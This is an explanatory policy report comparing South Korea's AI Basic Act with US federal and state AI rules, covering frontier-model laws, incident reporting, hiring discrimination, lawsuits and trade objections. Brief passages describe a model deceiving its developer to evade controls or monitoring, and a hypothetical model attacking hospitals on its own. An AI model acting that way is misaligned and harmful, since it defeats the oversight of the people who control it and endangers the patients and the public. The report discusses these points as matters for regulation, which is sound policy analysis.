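Korean companies that export to the EU will have to meet its stricter rules anyway. Park Jeong-ho, an executive at the Korean company NewenAI, told 이 and 남 that the rules will raise these companies' compliance costs but could make Korean AI more trustworthy and competitive. A vendor that has tested its hiring software for the European market could offer Korean employers the same version at little extra cost. Their job applicants would benefit from the tests but still would not get the notice or the explanation, because in the EU the employer provides those, not the vendor.

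## Comparison with the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI. The main federal statute aimed at an AI harm is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. It applies to people who post sexual deepfakes and platforms that carry them, two groups that Article 31 of Korea's AI Basic Act does not cover. Most other American rules on AI come from the states, older laws not specific to AI, and lawsuits.

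### Federal policy in December 2026

President Trump wants fewer state AI rules, and in an executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws lose part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Because an executive order only directs federal agencies, state AI laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

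In March 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress its legislative recommendations in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework recommends that Congress create no new AI regulator and leave the work to existing agencies that know each sector. It also recommends that states not regulate how companies develop AI, or penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their model, though states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. This is almost the reverse of the Korean design, in which one ministry applies one law to every sector, and is closer to the sector-by-sector rules that Park wanted for Korea.

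Congress has not agreed to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft that would preempt some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would suspend only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent auditor every six months. The sponsors have since introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that spend heavily on AI research and keeps the independent assessments, according to Obernolte's office.

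A September draft from US Senate negotiators would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would override state AI laws. In South Korea, Article 32 of the AI Basic Act gives MSIT no power to block models.

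Members of Congress have become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick way to pass a law. None of these proposals had passed by early December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### Frontier models in California, New York and Korea

California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill that influenced Korea's Article 32. That bill would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. California then adopted a milder law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*,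 copies most of SB 53's definitions word for word.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Korea, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁶ FLOPs, plus conditions on technology and risk |
| Annual revenue | Over $500 million for the full duties | Over $500 million for the full duties | No test |
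| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Not required |
| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, in a draft notice |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None in the article |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won (about $20,000), after an ignored order |

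Both state laws apply to companies that train frontier models. The RAISE Act places no duties on firms that only use another company's model or build applications on it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). MSIT's guidelines similarly assign the Article 32 duties to developers.

The state laws set two levels of duties. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions, and must report serious incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Article 32 has no revenue test, but this makes little difference in practice because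 few companies without large revenues or investors can afford to train the systems it covers.

The published framework is the most useful part of the American laws. In it, a large developer has to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors. The developer must then follow the framework, and New York can penalise it for failing to. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

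In July 2026, Naver dropped loss of control from its safety framework without explaining why. Under California's SB 53, a framework that ignored this danger would probably be incomplete, because the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 doesn't bind Naver unless the company trains a model above the law's threshold, but the same rule would help in Korea, which could add it to Article 32 of the AI Basic Act without deciding for companies how much risk is acceptable.

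The rule's weakness is that neither state sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply by choosing and publishing a lax threshold. Article 32 is stricter on paper because it requires developers to reduce risks, but MSIT has never defined how much they must reduce them.

Of California, New York and Korea, only California protects employees who report dangers in its frontier rules. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover legal fees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits from its final text.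 Korea would gain more from California's rule than New York would, because MSIT depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

New York focused on creating a supervisor, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive reports and be funded by large developers. These developers must file a statement on their ownership and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (김, 2026) reports that the state recently began registering companies. Charging developers for supervision would be one way to address the small budget of Korea's institute.

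The American penalties are 50 to 150 times Korea's maximum but still small relative to company revenue. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. New York's penalties for violating these duties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no such penalty.

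### After a cyberattack

Suppose that in spring 2027 a large developer finds from its logs that a criminal gang used the developer's newest model to attack a group of hospitals. The model found a weakness in the hospitals' network and wrote the code that shut the network down for two days. The gang directed each step, and the damage came to $40 million.

The developer would not have to report this attack in California or New York, although most people would call it a serious AI incident. Both states' laws require a report when a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Because the gang supervised the model, the attack would fall outside the definition even if 60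 patients died. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger would not apply either, because it covers only incidents that already meet the definition.

Suppose instead that the gang gave the model one instruction, and the model chose its targets, broke in and caused $1.2 billion in damage by itself. The developer would have 15 days after discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. New York would allow 72 hours after the developer had good reason to believe the incident had happened.

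| | Gang directs the model, $40 million in damage | Model attacks by itself, $1.2 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Report within 15 days |
| New York | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| Korea, under the draft notice | Within 24 hours, if misuse counts as an incident | Within 24 hours |

The Korean row assumes that the model meets all three conditions in the Enforcement Decree and that MSIT adopts its draft notice. The draft sets no minimum number of victims, and the hospital attack clearly caused the kind of harm it covers. But the developer could argue that a model which did what its user asked had not failed, so there was no incident to report. MSIT should specify in the final notice whether such cases count as incidents, since an attack directed by criminals is at least as likely as one a model carries out by itself.

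If the attack counts, the developer would also have to send MSIT the two follow-up reports. Without the notice, it would have no deadline for informing the ministry.

The American laws also require a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. This applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Korea's draft notice requires a report only after actual harm. Reports of such deception would be more useful to a government than most reports of damage already done, and MSIT could add this requirement to the notice in one sentence.

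The public would learn little about incidents in California, New York or South Korea. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. New York's office will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents each year from 2028, but Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require any similar publication.

The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation to test AI models before release. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for developers to share unreleased models with the government. By that month, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had review agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Korean institute has to negotiate for the same access from a weaker position because none of these companies is Korean.

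### Colorado and decisions about people

Colorado passed the closest American equivalent to Korea's high-impact rules in May 2024. The law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI in areas such as hiring to assess risks and prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was due to start in February 2026, but the state delayed it until June after businesses objected. Trump singled out the law in the December 2025 order, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect.

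The new law, SB 26-189, drops the high-risk category and the duty to look for problems beforehand, but it still requires companies that use AI to make decisions on matters such as employment or housing to tell the people concerned. Korea does almost the opposite. The supplier of fully automated hiring software there needs a risk management plan, but nobody has to tell a rejected applicant about the AI.

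Korea's approach is better if suppliers carry out their plans, because prevention also helps applicants who would never complain. But MSIT has suspended most inspections, and its guideline excludes tools that leave the final decision to a recruiter. Colorado's notice at least gives applicants a reason to ask questions. The two duties would work best together, but neither Korea nor Colorado now has both.

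New York City's rule is narrower and stricter. Since July 2023, employers there may not use automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it might detect software that penalizes career breaks, which women take more often, but it would miss age discrimination. The rule places this duty on employers, and Park thinks Korea should do the same.

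Texas also has a list of prohibited uses, which the Korean Act lacks. Since January 2026, it has banned developing or deploying AI intended to incite violence or self-harm, or to discriminate unlawfully. The intent requirement limits the ban, since discrimination by hiring software is usually unintentional.

Older US laws cover some of these accidents. Employment law can prohibit a selection method that disadvantages a protected group without a good business reason, even if the employer meant no harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers about AI, and in 2024 it announced a campaign against false claims about AI products. These laws have no list of high-impact areas and no exemption for companies that use AI internally. An American bank that built its own scoring model would still be subject to fair lending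 law, even though it supplies loans and not AI.

This system is also weak because its enforcement depends on the administration in office. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal effects alone. Discrimination by hiring software is rarely intentional, so the order leaves most such cases to states and private plaintiffs.

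### What private lawsuits add

Derek Mobley, a job applicant in his forties, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after being rejected by more than 100 employers that used its platform. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, even though it had never dealt with applicants directly. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

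A Korean applicant in Mobley's position has no comparable route under the AI Basic Act and can only report the vendor to MSIT. Korean law, like American law, forbids age and sex discrimination in hiring, so the larger difference is in procedure. American plaintiffs can use discovery, in which a court makes the other side hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath. This helps them find out what the system did, which is the hardest part of an AI case. Korean courts can order a party to produce documents, but their powers are much narrower. Group claims also matter, because few people would sue alone over one rejected application. Korea's pending class action bill would help people bring such claims.

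Lawsuits can also address harms that no AI statute lists. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her teenage son's suicide. She argued that the app's design was defective. Korea's product liability law covers movable goods, and it is disputed whether software by itself qualifies. The AI Basic Act would mainly have required the company to tell the boy he was talking to an AI.

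Compensation after a death is a poor substitute for preventing it, but the prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to change their products. The small awards in the Iruda case suggest that this incentive is weak in Korea.

But lawsuits take years, and they favour people who can find a lawyer to take the case. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them will not sue in either country. The RAISE Act does not let private parties sue over a breach, so New York's frontier rules depend on the attorney general much as Korea's depend on MSIT. The White House's proposal to stop states penalising developers for other people's crimes could also protect the company in the hospital example, depending on how Congress worded it.

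Korea could get most of the benefit of discovery, without the cost of the American system, by giving people access to a company's records on its high-impact AI once they show a plausible case. Article 34 already requires operators to keep those records for five years.

### The complaint that the Act is a trade barrier

American companies objected to the Korean rules before they took effect. In comments on the September 2025 draft of the Enforcement Decree, CCIA, the US technology trade association, argued that the compute threshold would cover American developers but leave out Korean and Chinese competitors. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model that used far less computing. The association wrote that this unequal treatment could conflict with Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under the US–Korea free trade agreement.

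The example is a good criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but a weaker argument that the threshold is discriminatory, because it is the same for every country's companies and California applies the same number to the same American developers. CCIA itself described the duties as "not onerous" and in line with what the industry already does voluntarily.

In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea and the United States promised that US companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital regulation. The fact sheet mentions network fees and platform rules but not the AI Basic Act. In its briefing for exporters, the US International Trade Administration describes the Korean regime as flexible compared with the EU's and does not call the Act a barrier. It says the market remains attractive and advises companies to assess their products before launch.

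MSIT's public defence of the Act has been that it regulates no more than necessary. Its answer to the industry's specific requests is in the final rules:

| CCIA's request | Final rules |
|---|---|
| Abandon the compute threshold | Kept at 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| Apply any threshold to models, not systems | Still applies to systems |
| Put all three conditions for coverage in the binding Decree | Adopted |
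| Delay enforcement by six months to a year | Grace period of at least one year |
| Drop or narrow the duty to publish the main points of risk plans | Kept, with an exception for trade secrets |
| Count only the final recipient as a "user" | Rejected; a hospital or employer can be a user |

The trade association got what it wanted on the two points that most delay or narrow the duties. This doesn't prove that its objections caused the changes, because MSIT was already considering a suspension of fines before the draft Decree existed, and Korean start-ups wanted relief just as much. The association more plausibly influenced the three conditions, because it had asked MSIT to move them from the guidelines into the Decree. MSIT did not give way on the threshold, which was the centre of the discrimination argument.
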